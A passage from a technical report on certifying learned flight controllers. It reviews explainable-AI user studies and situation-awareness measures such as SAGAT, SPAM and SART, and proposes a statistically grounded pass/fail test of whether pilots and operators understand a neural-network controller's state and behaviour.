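Other medical results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map added, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. The evidence is also mixed, as *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*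 (2024) reports a benefit in its title.

### Predicting a controller that learned from a score

Most of these experiments concern classification or advice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied something closer to a learned controller, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, 124 people with no AI training predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw what it did.

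One group saw saliency maps of the game, which showed how much the agent's predicted score changed when the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its health. A second group saw "reward bars", which split the predicted score into parts such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

The people who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who saw neither. But at three of the decisions, the group that saw both was the worst of the four at predicting the agent's next move, and the group that saw neither was the best. The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At some decisions where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing.

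Pilots need to predict what a controller will do next, which is a different skill from describing it well. Training and instructions can improve their descriptions of the controller without improving their predictions.

Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Similar bars could also help the designers of the altitude controller. If they had left airspeed out of the training score, someone might notice that it had no bar and ask why.

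### Air traffic controllers watching an agent

The most relevant recent study with operators is *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Air traffic controllers watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage a simulated sector. A display showed which other aircraft the agents had treated as relevant, and the controllers said aloud how they interpreted it.

In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots and judged Hawk too cautious. Without the display, they might have noticed an odd instruction but not the reason for it. They could also check the reason easily, because it concerned two aircraft on the screen rather than weights inside a network.

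The sessions show that experts can diagnose an agent's mistakes when their task is to comment on its reasoning. They are weaker evidence that a busy controller would do so. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the real food task, their preferences matched those from the prediction task rather than those from the real task done without thinking aloud. The researchers suspect that talking made people examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had to make a diagnosis, and the AI still misled them when they had good reason to distrust it.

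### Interpretable models, validation or reasons

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use models people can understand directly, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box.

This argument is hard to rebut for the altitude controller, which has only three inputs. Engineers could probably use a table or a formula with a handful of regions, and they could trace each entry to a requirement. A manufacturer that prefers a network should have to show what benefit justifies the extra uncertainty. The argument is weaker for a system that works from camera images, because nobody has an equally good formula for that task.

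The study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues supports interpretable models in one respect, although it is sometimes read as evidence against them. The researchers could see that the formula overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that it would misprice. An interpretable model can help engineers find errors before certification even if it doesn't help operators catch them later.

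In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current explanation methods can't reliably show that an individual decision is sound, so developers should concentrate on validating performance thoroughly. The disagreements between attribution methods and the results with biased models support their argument. Their advice suits medicine, where a trial can measure how clinician and device perform together. It is less satisfying for a level A flight controller, because no feasible test can establish its failure rate, or for a safety case that depends on the pilot noticing when something has gone wrong.

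Others hold that operators can't intervene sensibly without knowing why the system acted. Mehmeti and Gigante (2026) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* that a lack of transparency limits the use of reinforcement learning in air traffic control, though they tested their system only on a simplified problem. Pilots' organisations take a similar view. Overriding an agent that has detected a real conflict could be worse than leaving it alone, and an operator who knows which conflict the agent is responding to can judge whether it is real.

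That is a good argument for giving operators reasons they can check quickly, but it doesn't show that operators will check them. Researchers could test this by having controllers manage traffic themselves, some with the display and some without, while the agent makes a few planted mistakes.

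## Measuring what operators know about system state

Planted mistakes show whether operators notice a problem, but not what they believed about the system at the time. Researchers can measure those beliefs in a simulator, which records the true state of the aircraft and its controller. They can ask pilots about that state and mark the answers right or wrong. If pilots with one display answer more accurately than pilots with another, the first group knows more about the system. Researchers can make this comparison without agreeing on what makes a good explanation.

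Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. They sorted the tools into four groups: questions with right answers, operators' ratings of themselves, observers' ratings, and physiological signals such as eye movements. They found the most evidence of validity for the questions.

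### Freezing the simulator

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers start by listing the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the facts each decision depends on. For the altitude controller, one goal is to stay within the operational design domain. To decide whether to take over, the pilot needs to know the airspeed, whether it is falling, and where the limit is.

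Each fact then becomes a question. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a question should be relevant and clear, have an answer that is easy to mark, and not ask for an opinion. "How many knots is the airspeed above the controller's lower limit?" meets these requirements, but "Do you understand what the controller is doing?" does not.

During a simulated flight, researchers stop the simulator at a moment the pilot can't predict and blank the displays. The pilot answers a few questions from memory, and the flight resumes where it stopped. The researchers repeat this several times, then compare the answers with the simulator's log. The timing has to be unpredictable because a pilot who expects a stop can study the instruments just before it.

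### One freeze, scored

Suppose a simulated aircraft is holding 20,000 feet in icing conditions, which the developers included in the operational design domain. The crew sets the thrust by hand. The airspeed is 238 knots and falling by 6 knots a minute, and the network is commanding 8 degrees of pitch. The simulator freezes, and the pilot gets four questions.

| Question | True answer | Counts as correct | Pilot's answer | Score |
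|---|---|---|---|---|
| What mode is the autopilot in, and what is its target? | Altitude hold, 20,000 feet | Both parts right | Altitude hold, 20,000 feet | 1 |
| If nobody acts, will the nose rise, fall or stay within half a degree over the next minute? | Rise, from 8.0 to 8.6 degrees | Right choice | Stay | 0 |
| How far is the airspeed from the nearest limit of the controller's domain? | 18 knots above the lower limit | Right limit, within 5 knots | 40 knots above the lower limit | 0 |
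| Will you need to intervene within five minutes? | Yes | Right choice | No | 0 |

The answers to the first and third questions are in the log. For the other two, engineers restart the simulation from the point where it was frozen and let it run without the pilot. After three minutes the airspeed reaches 220 knots, the lower limit of the domain. The researchers must decide before the session when an intervention is necessary, for example when the aircraft would otherwise leave the domain within five minutes.

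The pattern of answers is more useful than the total of one out of four. This pilot knows the mode but not what it will lead to, so a larger mode indicator probably wouldn't help, but a display of the falling speed might. For the same reason, researchers should analyse each question, or each level of awareness, separately.

Evaluators also have to allow for guessing. Suppose pilots correctly answer whether intervention is needed at 60% of freezes. If those who didn't know guessed, and half their guesses were right, pilots knew the answer at only about 20% of freezes. The session should also include freezes where no intervention is needed, because otherwise a pilot who always answers "yes" would get full marks.

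Both pilots can fill in a sheet, which helps because they fly as a team. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, who list aircraft certification among the uses of such measurements, make the same point about teamwork. If only one pilot knows that the speed is falling, the crew may still recover in time, provided that pilot speaks up.

### Asking while the displays stay on

Critics often object that SAGAT tests memory. A pilot who can glance at the display doesn't need to remember that the airspeed is 238 knots. Some researchers go further and treat awareness as a property of the people and equipment together. On that view, blanking the displays removes part of what they want to measure.

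The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this by keeping the simulation running and the displays on. A tester, sometimes playing a colleague, offers a question, and the pilot accepts it when ready. The tester records the answer and how long it took. A pilot who knows the aircraft's speed, or knows exactly where to find it, might answer in two seconds, while one who has to search might need ten.

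SPAM is a fairer test of facts that operators can easily look up, but it can also make them seem better informed than they are. The Asiana pilot, for example, could have correctly answered a question about the mode by reading HOLD from the panel.

SPAM lets pilots postpone questions, and if they wait for a quiet moment, it will tend to miss the moments when they know least. In Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. A question can also warn the pilot, because looking up the airspeed to answer it may reveal the ice. The rest of the flight then tests someone who has had a hint. SAGAT has a milder version of this problem once the flight resumes.

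### Self-ratings

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is much cheaper. The most popular questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), has ten items. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula:

score = U − (D − S)

U is understanding, the sum of ratings for the quantity of information, its quality, and the person's familiarity with the situation. D is the demand on attention, from instability, complexity and variability. S is the supply of attention, from arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity.

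Suppose two pilots fly the iced aircraft and rate each item from 1 to 7. The first has not noticed the falling speed and finds the flight easy, while the second has noticed and is working out what to do.

| Pilot | Demand | Supply | Understanding | SART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not noticed the falling speed | 6 | 20 | 18 | 32 |
| Has noticed it | 18 | 20 | 15 | 17 |

The ratings are invented, but they show how the better-informed pilot can get the lower score. People can't report a problem they haven't noticed, and the formula lowers the score for a demanding situation. According to Moens and colleagues, most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. SART scores do tend to rise and fall with workload ratings, as self-rated awareness does with confidence.

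Researchers still use SART for new kinds of automation. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses it and a standard workload questionnaire for people supervising autonomous ground and air vehicles. These ratings are reasonable evidence of how hard the supervision feels, but a regulator shouldn't accept them as evidence that supervisors know what the vehicles are doing.

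Ratings are more useful when researchers attach them to questions with right answers. In the worked example, a pilot who is certain that no intervention is needed is more dangerous than one who gives the same answer with doubt, because a pilot in doubt is more likely to check.

### Eye movements, brain signals and injected failures

An eye tracker records where a pilot looks without interrupting the flight. If the pilot has not looked at the airspeed for two minutes, they probably don't know it precisely. Looking at the airspeed is weaker evidence that they do know it, since people can look at a number without taking it in. In one review that Moens and colleagues summarise, only four of the ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation between the two. Eye tracking also captures little beyond perception and becomes less reliable when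 the light varies, as it does in a cockpit.

Researchers are trying to measure comprehension and projection from brain signals. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested electrical recordings from 29 people and brain blood-oxygen measurements from 24, partly while they monitored automation. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) has a similar aim and suggests that automation could eventually adapt to what its operator knows. For certification, though, a method that learns to predict SAGAT scores from brain signals can't be better evidence than the scores it learns from. Workload and stress also affect many of these signals.

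Researchers can instead inject a failure and time the response. They might freeze the altimeter reading or make the network command a slow descent, then record when the pilot first reacts and whether the reaction is right. Designers need this reaction time to plan a handover from a monitor to a person. The eight-second pilot delay in the earlier handover example would have to come from this kind of test.

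A correct response to an injected failure doesn't prove understanding, since a reactor crew, for example, may just be following a symptom-based procedure. Each failure also surprises a given pilot only once. Injected failures and freezes therefore work well together, ideally with the freeze shortly after the failure begins but before any alarm sounds.

### What the evidence for SAGAT and SPAM shows

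*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two methods. One criterion was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference the researchers expected, such as one between two displays.

| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, the 64 studies that used it as intended | 94% |
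| SPAM | 64% |

Using SAGAT "as intended" meant freezing the scenario, testing enough people, and analysing the answers by question or by level of awareness. Other studies had departed from this, for example by asking questions only at the end or adding all the answers into one score. This is good practical advice, but the 94% probably overstates how well SAGAT detects differences. Small studies should miss more than 6% of real differences unless the differences are large, so the figure may partly reflect which results researchers publish. Endsley was also assessing a method she had invented.

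On the objection about memory, she found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. The evidence on whether the questions disrupt the operator's task is mixed. Some of the reviews that Moens and colleagues examined warn that SAGAT's freezes may alter performance. In another review, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm from SAGAT found any, while 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM worsened performance or workload. Answering SPAM's questions while flying is an extra task, although the method is meant to be less disruptive than SAGAT.

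The sharpest criticism concerns whether awareness predicts performance. Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that she had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, for SAGAT, SPAM and questions asked at the end of a trial, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in performance associated with awareness, which drops from about 21% to 8%.

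Endsley had also given a paper the full score for showing that awareness predicts performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. The typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation is 0.29, one test with 24 people has a 41% chance of being significant. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant rises to about 80%. Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, that chance would be about 14%.

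Endsley's defence was that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, since knowing the airspeed need not help a pilot follow a route more accurately, but researchers have to decide which facts are relevant before they see the results. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate association.

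How much this matters depends on what a manufacturer is trying to prove. If the safety case says that pilots will take over in time, good answers during a freeze support it only modestly, and the manufacturer should test the takeover itself. If a rule requires operators to understand the system's state, the answers are direct evidence of compliance, even if they don't predict anything else.

Moens and colleagues found little good evidence on the reliability of SAGAT, meaning whether the same crew would get a similar score on another day, and none for SPAM. In one study of nursing students, a measure of agreement among the questions ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low agreement is partly to be expected, because a pilot can know the mode without knowing the speed, but it still means a single total score may be unstable.

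### What pilots and reactor operators get wrong

Even conventional automation confuses experienced pilots. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long route in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training. The researchers built situations into the flight to expose particular misunderstandings, and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods without stopping the simulation.

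Just before takeoff, researchers asked each of 20 pilots how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle will push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step. When the researchers asked these pilots whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised what they had missed. The wording of a question can therefore give people the knowledge it is meant to test.

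The pilots also had to predict the two main autothrottle indications during takeoff. One of these, THR HOLD, indicates a state similar to the one that misled the Asiana pilot 20 years later. Five pilots named both indications, 12 named one and three named neither. On the approach, the researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the indication had disappeared, so an eye tracker would have recorded them as attentive.

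Sarter and Woods found that some pilots could recite facts about the automation but couldn't apply them in flight, which is a good reason to test knowledge in a simulator instead of a written exam. The study is small and the aircraft is old, but later evidence is consistent with its finding. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlights each change on the main flight display.

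The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) adapts SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. Reactor processes are often slow, so operators typically answer questions about whether a pressure or level has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and what it will do next. SACRI detected expected differences 75% of the time, but that figure comes from only four studies.

Questions for control room operators should be about the plant itself, since operators can read an instrument correctly and still be wrong about the plant. At Three Mile Island, a freeze would have revealed the operators' mistake only if it had included a question about whether the reactor as a whole was gaining or losing water, not just one about the level in the pressuriser. If every crew gave the same wrong answer, the designers would have good reason to suspect the instruments before blaming the operators.

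### When the controller is learned

Researchers have measured what operators of robots and autonomous vehicles know by freezing the task and asking questions. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised unmanned ground vehicles in a simulation that paused five times per session for questions on perception, comprehension and projection. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) applied the method to a real robot. The experimenters turned the participant's headset display white, stopped the robot, and asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings.

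The freezes came at three planned moments, such as when a remote-controlled car crossed the robot's path. Operators can anticipate planned freezes more easily than random ones, but planning ensures that something worth asking about is happening. The answers were easy to mark because a robot's position and heading are facts, whatever software controls it. Answers to questions about the controller are harder to mark.

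A question about a conventional autothrottle's mode has a correct one-word answer, such as HOLD, but the altitude network has no named modes. Researchers can still ask pilots about the conventional equipment around the network, such as whether the network or the backup is flying the aircraft and whether a filter is limiting the network's commands.

Testers can also ask pilots what the controller would do instead of asking them to name its mode: "If the speed fell by another 10 knots, would the controller raise the nose to hold height or lower it to regain speed?" Engineers can find the answer by feeding the lower speed into a copy of the network. If the network holds height above 230 knots and protects speed below that, pilots could learn these behaviours as if they were two modes. Engineers would first have to prove that the boundary lies at 230 knots in all the conditions the pilots will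 meet.

Questions about the controller's next action are also hard to score. In SAGAT studies, experts with full knowledge of the situation often supply the correct answers, but no expert can say from memory what a network will do, so engineers have to run it. In still air, one run from the point where the simulation was paused is enough. In turbulence, they could run 100 continuations with different gusts. If the nose rises in 97 of them, "rise" is a fair answer. If it rises in 55 and stays level in 45, they should drop the question or accept "can't tell" as correct.

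Random freezes can also make pilots look better at prediction than they are. Suppose the nose stays within half a degree for the next minute at 90% of randomly chosen moments. A pilot who always answers "stay" would score 90% without knowing anything about the controller. Researchers therefore need extra freezes just before the network does something noticeable, and they can find those moments by running it through recorded flights. If well-trained pilots still do no better than guessing at such moments, the problem may lie in the controller rather than in the pilots or the display. That result would be useful evidence about whether the controller meets the requirement in section 25.1302 that equipment behave predictably.

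Retraining the network can change the correct answers to questions about what it will do next. A manufacturer could save the aircraft's state at 200 freezes and run the old and new networks from each saved state. If the next action differs at 12 of them, experienced pilots may now be wrong in those situations, perhaps more often than newcomers, because they learned the old behaviour. The manufacturer would then know what to cover in training and which questions to ask again.

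A pilot's knowledge of how far the aircraft is from the limits of the domain is easy to score for airspeed, which the aircraft measures, but harder to score for ice. The simulator has an exact figure for the ice on the wings, while the pilot may have only a falling airspeed and a view through the window. Asking the pilot how thick the ice is would mostly test whether the cockpit provides that information. Researchers should record which facts were available to the pilot at each freeze, to distinguish a pilot who overlooked something from one who had no way to know it.

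## Setting a pass or fail test for operators' understanding

A pass or fail test of operators' understanding has to specify which facts about the system operators must know, which situations will show whether they know them, and how many correct answers are enough to pass. No aviation, nuclear or medical rule specifies all three for a learned controller, so the test described here is a proposal, built largely from methods that engineers and researchers already use.

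| Part of the test | Status |
|---|---|
| Comparing a machine with its user's beliefs about it | Published research method for conventional automation |
| Applying that comparison to a neural network | Proposal |
| Choosing tasks from a hazard analysis, injecting failures, freezing a simulator to ask questions | Established practice |
| Pairing every fault with a similar case in which the controller is right | Common in experiments, but a proposal as a condition of approval |
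| Bounds on error rates, with a correction for correlated answers | Standard statistics |
| Using those bounds as a pass mark for operators, and the rules for retesting | Proposal |

### Deciding what operators must know

Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, start from the fact that users don't need to know everything about a machine. Their example is a gearbox with three gears and eight internal states. The driver has to know the current gear and which gear a push of the lever will select. Low gear has three internal states, and pushing the lever up selects medium from L1 and L2 but high from L3. A display that shows only the gear is therefore inadequate. The driver must also be able to tell L3 from L1 and L2, which makes four conditions to distinguish instead of eight.

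Engineers find such gaps by using the display and the manual to model the user's beliefs as a second machine. They start both machines in the same mode, apply every possible event to both, and list the pairs of modes that can result.

Suppose the altitude system has three modes, NETWORK, BACKUP and MANUAL. The monitor switches it from NETWORK to BACKUP, and the display shows the change. Once the aircraft is close to its target again, the system returns to NETWORK without updating the display. If the backup reaches its pitch limit, the system switches to MANUAL and the display shows it. The ENGAGE button works only in MANUAL. The pilots' training covered the switch to BACKUP but not the other changes, and it taught them that ENGAGE always reconnects the network. The system and the pilots' model of it each have three modes, so there are at most nine pairs to check, and checking them reveals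 three kinds of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The user's model gives the wrong mode | The pilot thinks the backup is flying after the network has taken over again |
| Blocking state | The machine makes a visible change that the user's model lacks | The display changes from BACKUP to MANUAL, which the pilot did not know could happen |
| Augmenting state | The user's model includes a change that the machine can't make | The pilot presses ENGAGE in BACKUP and expects the network to return |

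Heymann and Degani require that a display and manual leave no error or blocking states. Designers should remove augmenting states too, because a pilot may wait for a change that never happens.

A computer can do the same comparison for larger systems, as Rushby (2002) showed in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with "altitude capture" armed, which should have levelled the aircraft off there. Near that height, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling off, and because capture was now disarmed, nothing would stop the climb. The aircraft reached about 5,500 feet, and the only sign of the problem was a small display window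 that had gone blank.

Rushby wrote down a belief that a pilot could reasonably hold, that once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The program Murφ tried every sequence of events and found the mismatch in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then applied a repair that two other researchers had proposed after examining the design by hand, and the program found a second mismatch, because selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture. Fixing that exposed a third, and the final version had seven states and no mismatches.

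He also modelled a forgetful pilot whose belief could flip at any moment. A light showing whether capture was armed prevented the pilot's actions from causing surprises, provided the pilot checked it before each action.

If the check finds no problems, that result applies only to pilots who hold the belief that the engineer wrote down. Rushby wanted to find error-prone designs. He did not try to describe any real pilot's mind or claim that his model matched the real autopilot. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined the method with simulation, but only tests with people can show what they believe.

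### Listing the modes of a network

The altitude network has no named modes, so engineers would have to create some. They could divide the range of flight conditions into cells and record what the network does in each. *NNSynth* (2021) runs the network only at the centre of each cell. This suits its purpose of building a new controller from the network's suggestions, but a test of pilots' understanding that did the same could miss mistaken beliefs. Suppose the network holds height above 230 knots and protects speed below that, and one cell runs from 226 to 236 knots. The network holds height at the centre, 231 knots, so the test would miss a pilot's mistaken belief that it also does so at 228.

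*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) is stricter, requiring the simple model for each region to contain everything the network controller can do there during one time step. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), current methods for building such models produce either small ones slowly or large ones quickly.

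No pilot can learn thousands of cells, so engineers also have to merge them into a few groups that matter for safety. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) do this in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* by calculating where each action remains safe. In one of their examples, a driver approaches a 10-metre-wide intersection as the light turns yellow for 4 seconds. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car can brake at 4 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and travel at up to 24 m/s.

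At 20 metres per second, the car needs 80 metres to stop, including the 30 it travels during the driver's reaction time. If the driver accelerates instead, the car covers 86 metres before the light turns red, so it clears the intersection only if it started within 76 metres of it. Between 76 and 80 metres, the car can neither stop in time nor clear the intersection. The driver needs to know only which of these three situations the car is in, not the exact distance.

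For the altitude controller, the groups might be "can hold altitude for the next five minutes", "pilot must intervene within five minutes" and "backup can no longer keep within 500 feet". The calculation would have to cover the whole control loop, including ice, which is close to the limit of what current verification tools can do. Pilots would also have to be able to tell the groups apart using what they can see in the cockpit. Oishi and colleagues assume that users take in everything on the display, so the test with pilots has to check this.

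An imperfect model of a network can still help engineers find surprises in its behavior. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts a small controller by matching a network's actions on sampled runs as closely as possible. This controller may be wrong between the samples, and *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that proofs about an extracted controller apply to the original network only under further conditions. But engineers can replay each suspected surprise on the real network and discard the false alarms. They need a proof only if they want to tell pilots that the network always behaves in a certain way.

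### Turning hazards into questions

The hazard analysis shows where safety depends on the pilot noticing something. At each of these points, the pilot must be able to make a particular distinction, which is tested with two cases. The controller is wrong or about to fail in the first case, and is right in the second, though the cockpit looks much the same in both. The table gives examples for the altitude controller.

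| Question during the freeze | Case that needs action | Matching case |
|---|---|---|
| Will you have to intervene within five minutes? | Ice is slowing the aircraft by 6 knots a minute | A gust has cost 10 knots and is passing |
| Will the aircraft level off at the selected altitude? | The network is commanding an unwanted slow descent | The crew has selected a lower altitude |
| Who will be flying in one minute: the network, the backup or you? | The backup is about to run out of pitch | The backup is about to return control to the network |
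| Is the aircraft climbing, level or sinking? | Ice has blocked the pressure port and the aircraft is sinking | The aircraft is level |
| Will the filter still be limiting the network in one minute? | The network keeps commanding a steep descent | The filter has trimmed one command in a gust |

Testers can also build cases from the mismatches found in the model comparison, using the sequence of events that comes with each one as a script. For Rushby's example, they would let the pilot arm altitude capture, fly close to the target altitude and change the climb rate. They would then freeze the simulator and ask the pilot whether the aircraft will level off.

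*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes predicting an agent's next action, its goal for the next few actions and its final goal. The test questions cover a minute or more ahead so that they fall between the next action and the final goal. A pilot has no use for predicting a single command when the controller issues ten per second, and a final goal such as "hold altitude" is too easy to predict.

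If the system gives explanations, the test should include those it would actually give when it is wrong. If a pressure port is blocked, the screen might show "level flight because altitude is on target", which accurately describes the network's response to a false reading. After the freeze, the fault should continue so that testers can see whether the pilot acts on what they know.

### How many operators

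Suppose the test requires 95% confidence that operators answer at least 95% of such questions correctly. If answers are independent, 59 correct answers in a row would meet this requirement. If 15 users each answer one question correctly, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 18%.

Asking each pilot ten questions produces answers faster, but a pilot who misunderstands the backup may get several of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by

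1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The test then needs 59 × 2.8, or about 166 answers, which means 17 pilots.

| Correlation | 5 questions each | 10 questions each | 20 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 pilots | 6 pilots | 3 pilots |
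| 0.1 | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 17 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

Longer sessions do little to reduce the number of pilots needed. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same pilot, the test would need 12 pilots even if each answered hundreds of questions. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the manufacturer can't check it from a test in which no pilot makes a mistake, so it should estimate the correlation from earlier trials in which pilots did.

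The correction is approximate, but it errs on the side of caution here. Suppose 21% of pilots share a misconception that makes them wrong on 24% of the questions, and the rest never make a mistake. This gives an average error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.2. A group of 17 pilots would then complete the test without an error only about 2.5% of the time.

The criterion covers the questions as a whole, which may not be what a regulator wants. Each pilot answers only two questions on each of the five distinctions, so a perfect result from 17 pilots bounds the error rate for any one distinction at about 10%. Lowering that bound to 5% requires 36 pilots. Supporting a claim that 95% of pilots make no mistakes requires 59 pilots, however many questions each one answers. For a distinction that could decide whether the aircraft survives, a separate bound seems worth testing the additional pilots.

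Requiring zero errors also rejects many good designs. If the true error rate averages 1% and varies between pilots in a typical way (a beta distribution with the same correlation), a design tested on 17 pilots has only about a 40% chance of passing. Testing 27 pilots and allowing two errors in 270 answers raises this to about 58% without lowering the confidence level. The manufacturer has to choose between the two plans before the test, because adding pilots after a failure would give a bad design a second chance to pass.

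### Guessing and blanket distrust

Pilots can guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, so the pass mark must be higher. If the requirement is that pilots know the answer 95% of the time, they must get 97.5% right. Showing that takes 119 independent answers, or 34 pilots under the same assumptions. Asking questions with more possible answers, such as "How many knots above the lower limit?", is a much easier way to reduce the problem.

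The matching cases expose pilots who distrust everything. A pilot who always intervenes gets half the cases right, and so does one who never intervenes, so both get about the same overall score as a pilot who guesses. Testers should report missed faults and needless interventions separately, as researchers do in signal detection studies, and set a limit on each.

The two limits need not be equal. Taking over needlessly in calm cruise does little harm, but failing to notice a descent could be fatal. In an insulin system, a patient who switches to manual dosing after every alert may be in more danger than one who leaves a sound controller alone.

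### With and without explanations

A pass mark applies to the whole design, so a display that passes without explanations doesn't need them to meet this requirement. To find out whether explanations help, a manufacturer has to compare a group of pilots who get them with a group who don't, using the same cases.

Comparing pilots with and without explanations requires more people than testing them against the pass mark. Suppose explanations raise the share of faults that pilots catch from 60% to 80%. Having the usual 80% probability of detecting this difference requires about 79 independent answers per group. If each pilot faces four faults, and each pilot's answers have the same correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 32 pilots per group, or 64 in total. With a smaller trial, researchers could easily fail to detect that an explanation helps or harms.

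*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and tested whether they could recognise why a learned agent had failed. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant tried two explanation methods. This stops differences between people from affecting the comparison, but what someone learns from the first method may help with the second, so testers should vary the order and use new cases.

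*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to predict an agent's next action, gave them an explanation and asked again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's explanations as with two alternatives or no explanation, and the paper's explanations did about as well as ones written by human experts. This is good evidence that an explanation can improve prediction, but part of the gain over no explanation could come from having a second try, and the study did not test people while they were flying an aircraft.

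### Training, rare faults and small crews

Manufacturers may teach to the test, and to some extent they should, because a pilot who has learned that the controller's domain ends at 220 knots knows something useful. Memorised answers to particular scenarios are much less useful. To keep operators from passing on memorised answers, an independent assessor could draw cases with different speeds, weights and causes from a large bank after the manufacturer has fixed the training.

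Rare faults are harder to test. Testers can simulate any fault they have thought of, but pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Five faults in one afternoon keep them far more alert than years of uneventful flying would. Spreading the faults over several sessions, with long quiet periods and many ordinary freezes, makes the test more realistic but can't reproduce years of routine. The test therefore shows what pilots can recognise when reasonably alert, which is probably more than they would recognise in service.

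Pilots also forget what they learned in training, and a controller that seldom fails gives them little practice. Testing them the day after training would not show how much they forget. If they return for simulator training every six months, the fairest time to test them is just before each session, when they remember least.

A new type of reactor may have only six trained crews. If each crew answers ten questions correctly, the upper bound on the error rate is about 13%, with the same correlation of 0.2. Unlimited questions would lower it only to about 9.5%. The applicant should therefore assume in the safety case that crews miss up to 13% of such faults. If the plant can't tolerate that, it needs another automatic barrier.

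### Retesting after an update

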